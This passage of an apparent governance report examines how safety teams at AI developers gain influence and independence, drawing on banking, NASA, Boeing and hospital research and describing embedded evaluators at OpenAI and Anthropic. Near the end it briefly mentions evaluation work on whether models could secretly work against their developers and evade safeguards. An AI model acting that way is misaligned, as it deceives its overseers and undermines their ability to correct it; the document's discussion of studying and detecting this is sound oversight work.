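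For example, a safety team at an AI developer could design a one-page forecast with the head of product. For each model due in the next six months, it would list the dangerous capabilities the team expects, the tests the team still has to run and how many days they will take. If the chief executive used the forecast to set launch dates, the team would change the schedule without having formal authority over it. The head of product would also learn in March, instead of in the last week of August, that a three-week delay was likely.

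This is harder at an AI company than at a bank. A bank usually bears much of the loss when it misjudges a risk, so its executives have a selfish reason to want good warnings, but the harm from a misused AI model may fall mostly on people outside the company. A head of product who is invited to help design the page may also try to make it less alarming, so it matters that Saxon's risk managers kept control of their tools.

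### Scarce skills and the threat to leave

Employees can also gain influence by being hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that the people who build AI models may have more power than their chief executives. An AI expert once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but when he wrote, standout researchers were receiving pay packages of $5 million or more a year.

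A threat to leave works if executives believe it and if the loss would hurt more than giving in. Suppose that delaying a launch would cost a company $50 million and losing its safety team would cost $200 million. If executives see a 10% chance that the team will leave, refusing its demand has an expected cost of $20 million, so they will launch. At 40%, the expected cost is $80 million, so they will delay. The threat starts to work at 25%. One researcher who threatens to resign usually achieves little because the company would lose less if she left, and her managers may doubt that she will.

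The most successful threat of this kind came after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Altman, in November 2023, when nearly all the staff said they would leave unless he came back. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat credible, and Altman returned within days. Fewer employees would probably have backed a demand to slow down the company's products, because many own shares that lose value if the company falls behind.

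Safety staff may have less of this power than the researchers who train models. A company needs its training team to produce its next model, but without the team that tests for dangerous capabilities, it can release that model sooner, unless a law, a customer or its own rules require the tests. Losing the testing team would still embarrass the company and make hiring harder. But Brookings notes that some people have resigned from AI companies because they could not change the company's direction, and that others will take their place, often with similar ideas.

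People who leave also give up whatever influence they had. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to have to blow the whistle if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he saw nothing that would protect him. Several of the people they interviewed mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who worked on AI ethics at Google. Google employees publicly condemned her departure in 2020, but she did not return. Their protest did not threaten the company's next product, whereas a mass resignation would have.

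### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest recent attempt at collective influence is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,100 employees and endorsed by both Anthropic and OpenAI as companies. With that many signatures, executives can see that the concern is not limited to a few safety researchers, and signatories can see that others agree with them, which may make it easier to raise the subject at work.

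It is less clear whether the letter changed a decision, because a company can publicly endorse a letter without changing a launch date or reallocating computing power. The letter is also weak evidence of what employees could achieve against their executives' wishes, since the two companies endorsed it. Anyone who signed knowing that their employer supported the letter risked little, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people would resign.

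The timing also makes the letter's influence hard to establish. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face in the same month, and the attack could have prompted both many of the signatures and OpenAI's later delays to Astra. Minutes showing that executives postponed a training run because of the letter would be good evidence of influence, as would a difference between companies that had faced similar incidents but different levels of pressure from their staff. The endorsements by themselves show agreement about the pace of AI development, which is useful to employees mainly because they can quote it back to executives later.

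### Do insiders change the company or lend it credibility?

Critics of AI companies argue that safety staff overrate their own influence and mainly improve the company's image. They say a well-known safety team makes the company look careful, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter laws. In their view, if the team rarely changes a decision, the company gets this benefit while giving up little, and the staff would do more good elsewhere. Some scholars made the same criticism of corporate ethics teams, using the term "ethics washing".

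Defenders of having safety staff inside AI companies argue that engineers will take concerns about their work more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who has those concerns than if they talk only to each other. Safety staff also have access to information that outsiders lack, and can leave a written record of the warnings executives received. A team with little influence today may gain more when an accident or a new chief executive changes the company's priorities.

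The last two arguments depend on what the staff would eventually do. A record is of little use if nobody outside the company reads it, and someone who has stayed silent through several bad launches, waiting for a better moment, may stay silent through the next. The critics must assume that an empty post would be better than a weak team. If the company would fill the post with someone less worried about safety, its image would hardly suffer and its decisions might get worse.

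Ali and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They reject "ethics washing" as too simple because the workers they interviewed did get some products changed. But the changes depended on who happened to be on the product team and whether those people cared. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Rakova and colleagues measured how much credibility the staff gave their employers, so the interviews cannot show whether the good outweighed the harm.

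The critics' case is strongest when a company advertises its safety team but no launch depends on the team's findings. Robinson's safety reports at OpenAI had two effects that can be hard to separate. They gave the public real information about the company's models, but they also helped the company appear open about risk while he struggled to change how it worked.

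## Whom safety staff report to, and what closeness does to independence

A tester who works beside the people training a model can see which shortcuts they took, ask about an odd result the same afternoon and hear about plans before anyone writes them down. But the manager who gives her this access may also set her pay, approve her requests for computing power and decide whether she joins the next project. If she finds a problem that would delay that manager's launch, she has a personal reason to understate it.

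This dependence comes from work and relationships as well as money. A tester who helped design a safeguard judges her own work if she later tests it, which auditors call a self-review threat. She may also have come to like the people whose model she is about to criticise, or to share their view of which risks are acceptable.

A safety team is useful only if it both finds problems and reports them plainly. Suppose a team inside the training group finds 80% of serious problems but reports only 60% of those plainly. Executives then get a clear account of 48% of the problems. A team in a separate organisation might find 50% and report 90% of those plainly, which comes to 45%, so moving the team out would make little difference. If the first team stayed where it was but someone outside the training group set its pay, it might plainly report 85% of what it found, and executives would get a clear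 account of 68%. This invented example shows why a company might want to keep the safety team working inside the training group but have it report to someone outside.

### Woods's four requirements

After NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, congressional staffers reviewed the agency's plans to reform its safety office. They asked David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who had advised the accident inquiry, how to design an organisation that could question its leaders' view of risk. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) recounts telling them that it must be independent, involved, informed and informative.

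An independent safety organisation challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk. An involved one takes part in selected everyday decisions, such as whether a vehicle is ready to fly or whether to exempt a project from a technical standard. To be informed, a safety organisation must find out for itself how people do the work, which may differ from how managers imagine it. To be informative, it must use what it learns to show where the wider organisation should change or spend money.

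Woods acknowledges that these requirements conflict, and the conflict is easiest to see between independence and involvement. To make the safety organisation independent, he wants its funding to bypass the managers it questions, and its leaders to be chosen by, and answer to, someone outside the normal chain of command. To be involved, its staff have to spend their days with those same managers and help them make decisions. At an AI developer, a safety team with the power to grant waivers would learn about every request to skip a test. But once it had granted a waiver, it would share responsibility for the launch, and reporting a problem that the test would have caught would mean admitting its own mistake.

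Staying out of such decisions also has a drawback. Woods warns that managers who see safety staff as a threat can sideline them and keep them busy counting things that don't matter. He adds that having a say in top-level decisions can itself leave a safety organisation disconnected from operations. A head of safety who moves to the executive floor and starts reporting to the chief executive might therefore know less about the models than before.

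He also describes a problem he calls "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff pour cold water on a project by raising questions that stop it, but when its managers ask for help, the staff have nothing to offer. He proposes giving the safety organisation substantial resources and the authority to decide how to spend them. For an AI safety team, these might be engineers and computing power that it could lend to projects to fix problems quickly. But the team would then end up assessing more of its own work.

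Woods's argument draws on accident research, and he did not test it by comparing organisations. Banking is the best place to look for measurements of the effects of reporting lines.

### Risk officers in the 2007–2008 financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer oversees all the risks the bank takes. The chief executive may want to make a trade that would raise this year's profits, and the officer may want to stop it. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether it mattered if the officer reported to the chief executive or the board. They compared information on American banks from 2006, the last full year before the crisis, with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

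Of the 372 banks in the full sample, only 85 large ones disclosed enough about reporting lines. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, Aebi and colleagues estimated that, compared with the other banks, returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board and 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

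An investor with $100 in the average large bank had about $74 left at the end of the period. By the smallest estimate, an otherwise similar bank would have left the investor with about $98 if its risk officer reported to the board and about $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, a measure of profit, was also higher when the officer reported to the board.

A seat among the top executives, by contrast, made no clear difference to share returns. All six officers who reported to the chief executive had one, as did five of the seven who reported to the board. Those five were close to senior management without depending on the chief executive alone, which is roughly the combination Woods recommends. Banks with a board risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met often. By the study's estimates, it took six or seven meetings a year to make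 up the difference, and the average committee met about four times.

But the main result depends on 13 banks, and one or two collapses among the six could account for much of it. The banks also chose their own reporting lines. A cautious board that wanted to hear directly from the risk officer might also have told the bank to buy fewer risky mortgages, which would have helped the bank whoever the officer reported to. Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the banks to choose those lines. But they would have needed something else to rule out caution as the common cause: a change in reporting lines that didn't otherwise affect returns, as new airline routes changed access to factories in Giroud's study. They say nothing like that was available.

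Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used a larger dataset and a broader measure. They scored risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009 at 72 bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. Four parts of their index concern the risk officer's standing: whether the bank had a risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent members had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average. The index doesn't include whom the risk officer reported to, so the study is about status and oversight more generally.

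They measured risk by the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the typical bank. In one comparison, a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had a loss 5.4% smaller, or about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. In a comparison of each bank with itself in other years, the loss was 13.2% smaller, or about 4.1%. Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher share returns during the crisis.

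Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a change in attitude, such as when a frightened board cuts the bank's risks and promotes its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not entirely explain their results. However, they think that changing attitudes and the risk officer's influence both matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

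They also found that banks hit hard by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. So the companies that most need a powerful risk officer may be the least likely to appoint one, even after a crisis. Some AI developers would grant the title without the power, so a regulator who required every developer to raise the status of its head of safety might get a smaller benefit than the bank figures suggest.

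### NASA before Challenger and Columbia

NASA's two shuttle disasters show what can happen when safety staff are absent from a decision, and when they are present but not independent. On 28 January 1986, a seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed in cold weather, causing the shuttle to break apart soon after launch and killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated, led by William Rogers, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

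In a telephone conference with NASA managers the night before the launch, engineers from the booster manufacturer had argued against flying in the cold. Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. The commission also found that two NASA centres had put their safety offices under the organisations whose work those offices were supposed to check. It recommended a new safety office at headquarters, whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. NASA created the office that year.

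That did not prevent the loss of Columbia. A piece of foam hit its wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth two weeks later, again killing seven people. This time safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had gone along with the analysis instead of questioning it independently. They relied on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and in arguments the programme's engineers usually had more information and better means of analysing it. The board recommended a separate technical authority to decide on all waivers from technical requirements. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

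Neither inquiry measured the effect of distance. The telephone conference before Challenger's launch linked people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, and some of the engineers' alarm may not have come across by phone. But two of the NASA managers who had heard the objections called the manager of the shuttle programme later that night about other matters. He learned nothing of the dispute because the two managers treated it as settled at their own level and did not mention it. Many of the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's damaged wing worked at the same centre in Houston as the managers who turned them down.

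Woods argues that safety staff feel bold enough to hold up production after an accident, but that the pressure to produce takes over again as the memory fades. He thinks this happened at NASA before both disasters. If he is right, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may have given AI safety teams more independence than they will have in a few years, unless their companies change who pays and appoints them before then.

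### Boeing's headquarters and its engineers

Boeing is the best-known case in which critics blame physical distance. In 2001 the company moved its headquarters from Seattle, close to its main airliner factories, to Chicago, partly so that senior executives would be less involved in any one division's daily business. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people in total. Many critics concluded that executives far from the factories had stopped listening to engineers. In 2022 Boeing announced that it would move its headquarters again, to Arlington, Virginia, near Washington.

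The moves are weak evidence for this. More than 17 years passed between the first move and the first crash. Boeing had also merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997, given more work to suppliers and faced heavy competition from Airbus. The managers of its airliner division stayed in the Seattle area, so the people running the 737 MAX programme worked near many of its engineers throughout. Distance from Chicago might have made it harder for engineers to persuade the chief executive, but it can't explain why nearby managers did not act on what engineers told them.

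In a 2020 report on its investigation of the crashes, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed pressure over costs and schedules, mistaken assumptions about the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing's withholding of information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It also criticised a conflict of interest. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf while Boeing pays them. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

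Until 2019, Boeing's engineers mostly reported to the heads of the business units whose aircraft they designed. That year, Boeing changed the structure so that they would report to the company's chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. Engineers could still sit beside the same production managers, but those managers no longer led their reporting chain.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported finding a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees over the company's safety culture. The panel, which reported to the FAA, had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed more than 250 people. Boeing had reorganised the management of the employees who act for the FAA. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly over salaries and the order of layoffs.

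Boeing had therefore changed its reporting lines more thoroughly than it had changed who could retaliate against an employee for an unwelcome finding. The panel did not investigate particular accidents, and it had no similar company with headquarters near its staff to compare with Boeing. Distance could explain the disconnect the panel described, but executives who share a building with their staff can also misjudge what the staff think. When Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in August 2024, he said he would base himself in Seattle. Even if safety improves, it will be hard to tell how much his location contributed, because Boeing changed many other things around the same time.

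### Designs that try to keep both access and independence

Companies have several ways to limit the dependence that comes with access. The table compares the ones that AI developers could most easily adopt.

| Design | Access to the work | Who controls pay and dismissal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate line to the board | Depends on whether the team also joins projects | The board or one of its committees | Directors meet rarely and may not understand the models |
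| Dual reporting | High | A manager outside the project | Project managers may still influence appraisals |
| Rotation | High, but partly lost at each move | Depends on the employer | Newcomers need time to learn |
| Internal audit | Broad, but often after the event | The board | Auditors may lack the skills to judge the work |
| Embedded evaluator | High if the contract allows it | The evaluator's own employer | The developer grants the access and may pay for it |

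When a safety team has a separate reporting line to the board, the directors choose its head and decide whether to keep them. Under rules from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, a bank's governing body appoints and removes both the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. The chief executive can argue with the risk officer but can't simply dismiss her. This protection depends on the directors, though. If they meet four times a year and like the chief executive, a head of safety may see little point in appealing to them. Even internal auditors can be reluctant to report bad news to a board.

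Under dual reporting, each safety specialist has a project manager, who assigns daily work, and a manager in a central safety organisation, who decides her pay and promotion and settles any dispute over a finding. She still works closely with the people she assesses but depends less on them. This can protect her only if the company says in advance which manager prevails. If the central manager bases the specialist's appraisal mainly on the project manager's comments, she has little protection, even though the organisation chart looks much the same. In July 2026, OpenAI instead put its safety team under a leader who is also responsible for research.

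Rotating staff limits how long they work with the same people. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's outside audit to step down after five years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and has long limited their stay at one site to seven years. An AI developer could hardly wait that long, since it may release several generations of models in two years. But if it moved its testers every six months, they would leave just as they learned where to look for a project's problems.

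An internal auditor who expects to move into management may also be reluctant to offend a future boss. Research has found lower-quality financial reports at companies that routinely staff internal audit this way. A safety tester who hopes to join the team that trains the models is in a similar position, so a company that rotates its safety staff would do better to move them between projects than into the groups they have just assessed.

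### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's methods for managing risk work, and report to the board rather than to senior management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first published in 2023, Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers create an internal audit team. He uses a model in which companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines. Research and product staff would form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Specialists who advise and challenge them, such as a safety team, would form the second. Internal audit would be the third and would check the other two.

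This relieves the safety team of the difficult job of auditing its own work. The team could help engineers build a safeguard, while the auditors, who had no part in building it, checked whether the company had tested it properly and acted on the results. For example, they might take ten recent launches and check whether each model went through the tests that company policy required, who approved any exceptions, and whether executives saw the results before deciding to launch. They wouldn't need to rerun the tests.

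Schuett expects auditors to find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last limit may be the most serious at an AI developer. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established standards, but there is no agreed way to show that an AI model is safe. People who know enough to judge a test for dangerous capabilities could probably also earn much more designing one.

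Internal audit also tends to examine past decisions. This helps a company check whether its procedures work over a year, but it will rarely stop this month's launch. The auditors are still employees, whose shares or options may lose value if they report something that damages the company.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers have traditionally received a model shortly before its release, given it questions or tasks, and reported how it behaved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that such results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An embedded evaluator who can watch the training and question the engineers has more ways to find out why a model behaves as it does.

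In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work.

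Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide noted that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Faculty's staff don't depend on Anthropic for promotion, but Accenture has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding, which would avoid this conflict.

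Companies can also control evaluators by controlling what they publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Yet two people told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publications because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

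The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns how one company trains its best model could help a competitor, even by accident. But the details a competitor would want may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. A rule that lets evaluators say what kind of information a developer removed, and whether the removal affected their conclusions, would protect many secrets while helping readers judge how much the omissions matter.

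Even evaluators with no contract to lose can go easy on a developer to protect future access for themselves and other evaluators. After the attack on Hugging Face, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reported that they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about what to write and redact.

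Evaluators also depend on employees, who in turn depend on the company. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. If many employees feel this way, even an evaluator who works in the company's offices could hear little from them.

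ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks of the four organisations that OpenAI signed up in November. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish what it finds, but its analysis is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes part of its role closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

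OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, publication and dispute resolution, which the open letter's signatories might welcome in principle. Mowshowitz praised the choice of organisations but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The lack of access to internal messages supports his argument, as do the limits on whom Apollo's staff may talk to, because an employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues would struggle to do her job.

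Under these arrangements, the developer keeps most of the power because it chooses the evaluators, sets their tasks and decides whether to invite them back. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem because the regulator employs them and the law guarantees their access. Anthropic has proposed legislation that would give AI evaluators some of this independence. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would rate and assign evaluators so that companies could not choose a lenient one. Accenture would probably not qualify under that rule while it runs a joint business with Anthropic. Assigning evaluators would also prevent a developer from replacing a strict one. However, the developer could still respond to an unwelcome report by showing the next evaluator less, unless the law also specified what evaluators may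 see.

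## Whether staff speak up when executives are close

A safety tester may keep quiet about what she finds even if she has early access to a model, a manager outside the project and a desk near the chief executive's office. Research on employee voice suggests that before people speak up, they judge whether it is safe and whether it will do any good. A tester who expects punishment may hide a problem that her boss would gladly fix. She may also stay silent under a boss who never punishes anyone if she expects no response, because making the case takes time and may annoy her colleagues.

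In a simple model of these judgments, she speaks up when *pB* is greater than *qC*. Here *p* is the chance that speaking up leads to a fix, *B* is how much she values the fix, *q* is the chance that speaking up harms her, and *C* is how bad that harm would be. Suppose *B* is 100 and *C* is 400. If she sees a 20% chance of a fix and a 4% chance of harm, she compares 20 with 16 and speaks up. If the chief executive then moves in next door, she might see a 30% chance of a fix, because he can order one, but a 10% chance of harm, because he knows her name and approves promotions. She compares 30 with 40 and keeps quiet. Few people do this arithmetic, but it shows how moving an executive closer can make speaking up more useful and still make staff less likely to do it.

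A nearby executive can also shift either judgment the other way. If the tester sees him thank a colleague for stopping a launch rehearsal, she learns that reporting bad news is safer than she thought. If he hears three warnings in a month and does nothing, she sees that too. If he worked in another city, she might have assumed that the warnings never reached him.

### Fear of managers further up the chain

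For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews in two manufacturing units and two research and development units of a multinational technology company. Survey answers about speaking up had differed widely between the units. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses. A tester who reports to OpenAI's head of safety is probably about four levels below Altman, who could therefore affect her willingness to speak up even if they seldom talk.

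The employees had different worries about immediate bosses and higher leaders. With immediate bosses, expecting no result outweighed fear by about 1.8 to 1, mostly because the boss seemed unable to act, according to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study. With higher leaders, fear was the bigger worry, and employees who expected no result thought the leader would not care enough to act. Much of the fear came from a general deference to authority, not from anything the leader had done. An executive who becomes closer to a safety team may therefore give staff someone with the power to act on their concerns, but still make them nervous about speaking up, even if the executive is friendly.

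Middle managers often avoid asking for ideas because they lack the authority to carry them out, as UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* explains. A safety team's manager might stop asking about problems in model training if only the head of research can change it. Regular meetings between the team and the head of research could help, but they could also leave the manager feeling bypassed. Research on such "skip-level" meetings is scarce, according to *Being Bypassed*, an exploratory study of American technology managers.

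Detert and Treviño found that formal channels such as hotlines, open-door policies and scripted meetings with senior managers may make employees feel less safe, because a company that needs them seems to admit that ordinary conversation is risky. One employee seemed to doubt the ombudsman's independence, asking who paid the ombudsman's salary.

The leaders who mattered most also differed between units. They were plant directors in manufacturing and divisional leaders in research and development, who could settle their unit's main uncertainties. For an AI safety team waiting for computing power, the equivalent may be the head of research, in which case moving the team next to the chief executive would bring it closer to the wrong person. However, these were interviews at one company, and they recorded why people spoke up or stayed silent, but not how often.

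### Shared silence and invited input

Employees can learn from colleagues to keep quiet about problems without ever having tried to raise one. In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory of organisational silence, in which most people in a company know about a problem but nobody tells the managers. They traced this silence partly to managers' fear of negative feedback and partly to three beliefs managers may hold: that employees mainly look after themselves, that managers know best, and that agreement is healthy while dissent is not. Managers with these beliefs tend to keep decision-making to themselves and dismiss bad news. Their employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and new recruits learn this from them.

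Staff who sit near the executives might correct such a conclusion if it is out of date. A researcher who has heard that the chief executive hates delays may see him accept one calmly. But she can only see his reaction if somebody gives him bad news, and where staff have long kept quiet, nobody may be willing to be the first.

Some subjects stay off limits even where people discuss mistakes freely. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What You Still Can't Say at Work* calls these unwritten limits "deep rules". One of its examples of what employees do not tell senior leaders is "I think we're growing and making enough money right now." A safety researcher who wants to postpone a profitable model has to say something close to this. An executive who hears about software faults every day could easily, and mistakenly, believe that staff tell him everything.

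Leaders can make it easier for staff to speak up by asking for their views. Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies and reported in 2006 that people in higher-status professions felt safer speaking up. The difference was smaller where the doctors in charge invited other people's views and showed appreciation for them. Staff who felt safer also took more part in efforts to improve care. The survey can't show that the invitations narrowed the gap, since doctors may find it easier to invite comments from a confident team. But it suggests that an executive who sits nearby and waits to be approached will hear mostly from those with the highest status. At an AI developer, these may be the researchers who train the models rather than those who test them.

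### A trial of executive visits in hospitals

Many hospitals send senior managers to the wards to ask staff about problems. Tucker and Singer (2013) tested this practice in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*. They selected 92 American hospitals at random, then randomly assigned 24 to run a programme of visits for 18 months from January 2005. The other 68 served as controls.

Senior managers, such as the chief executive and the heads of medicine and nursing, each spent 30 minutes to two hours watching people work in one part of the hospital, such as the emergency department. They could also hold an open meeting there about safety. They then met the area's own manager and some of its staff to discuss problems and decide what to do about them. Each cycle took about three months, and then the senior managers moved on to another area.

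Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. The main comparison covered 56 work areas in 19 hospitals that had completed the programme and 138 similar areas in 48 control hospitals. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the visited areas and stayed at about 3.8 in the others. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size and finances, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme had lowered the rating by 0.17 points.

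That decline is small, and it is in perceived performance. The hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents, and the study did not test whether nurses became more or less willing to speak up. Four of the 24 hospitals did not complete the programme, 20 control hospitals dropped out of the second survey, and only 39% of the staff who received that survey answered it. But because the researchers chose the hospitals at random, the result does not depend on managers who were already enthusiastic about visits.

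The visits did uncover problems. Each area identified an average of 19 and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect that the harm came from asking for concerns and then not doing enough about them. Tucker said in Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* (2014) that visits can backfire if managers raise expectations and fail to meet them.

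### Which ways of handling problems did better

Results varied widely, so Tucker and Singer looked at what the more successful areas had done. Twenty-four areas in eight hospitals had scored each problem by multiplying its severity, from 1 to 10, by its likelihood, from 1 to 3. One hospital gave a 20 to the trouble newly diagnosed diabetics had getting blood sugar meters. It gave a 5 to the storing of protective equipment on bedside tables, which it solved by buying carts.

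Nurses' ratings improved more in areas where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, meaning staff could fix them within 30 days. In the study's regression, an area that solved only easy problems would have gained about one point more than an area that solved only harder ones. Ratings also improved more where senior managers took responsibility for seeing that problems were solved, by an estimated 0.79 points if they did so for all problems rather than none. (The paper's text links these gains to much smaller differences between areas, which does not fit its coefficients.) More visits were not associated with better ratings.

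Solving more of the highest-scoring problems made no clear difference. This is weak evidence against tackling them, because the areas had solved 88% of these problems on average, leaving little variation to compare. The researchers also didn't assign any of these approaches at random, so managers who took responsibility for problems may have been better managers in other ways.

The visits give some idea of what went wrong. In one emergency department, the manager spent a whole safety meeting asking staff to rank their problems and left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. On a ward at another hospital, the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once. Senior managers saw this for themselves and agreed with staff to move it to a larger space. The ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

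### Telling staff what happened next

An earlier trial suggests that visits by executives can persuade the staff who take part that management will act on their suggestions. In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) randomly divided 23 units of a Texas hospital into two groups. Executives visited one group three times, about four weeks apart. Afterwards, nurses' average views of safety did not differ between the two groups. But 77% of nurses who had taken part in a visit agreed that management would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 61% of nurses who had not.

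Attendance was voluntary, so nurses who already trusted management may have been more likely to come. The executives also asked participants to tell two colleagues about the session, but the units as a whole showed no improvement, so a good conversation with an executive may do little for people who only hear about it.

A larger study suggests that follow-up after executive visits matters. Sexton, Adair and colleagues (2017), in *Providing feedback following Leadership WalkRounds is associated with better patient safety culture*, analysed 16,797 survey responses from 829 work settings in 31 Michigan hospitals. They asked staff whether they had heard about risks the hospital had reduced because of these visits. In the quarter of settings where staff most often said yes, scores for safety culture were 15% to 27% higher than in the lowest quarter, depending on the measure.

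This fits Tucker and Singer's explanation, because an employee could say yes only if the hospital had done something and told her about it. But Sexton and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, and they acknowledge that feedback may result from a good culture rather than cause it. The same people also answered both sets of questions, so a nurse who liked her workplace might have rated everything favorably. Several of the researchers worked for the firm that ran the survey.

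The two findings are compatible if visits help only when managers act and report back. The wider research gives some reason to trust the less favorable one. *The evolving literature on safety WalkRounds* (Singer and Tucker, 2014) reviewed 43 studies, of which 33 reported benefits. Most of these described one hospital or a few that had chosen to run the visits, and hospitals with disappointing results may not have published them. The three most rigorous studies, including Singer and Tucker's own trial, were less positive.

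The review also describes how visiting executives can discourage staff from speaking up. Some used visits to check up on staff. Others steered the conversation towards subjects they had chosen, or believed they understood safety better than the people doing the work. Staff talked more about equipment and facilities than about difficult communication between professions. Broken equipment may be more common, but it is also easier to bring up because mentioning it blames nobody in the room. Safety staff at an AI developer might likewise tell a visiting executive that their test servers are slow, but not that the head of research pressed them to shorten a test.

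### When auditors report to the board

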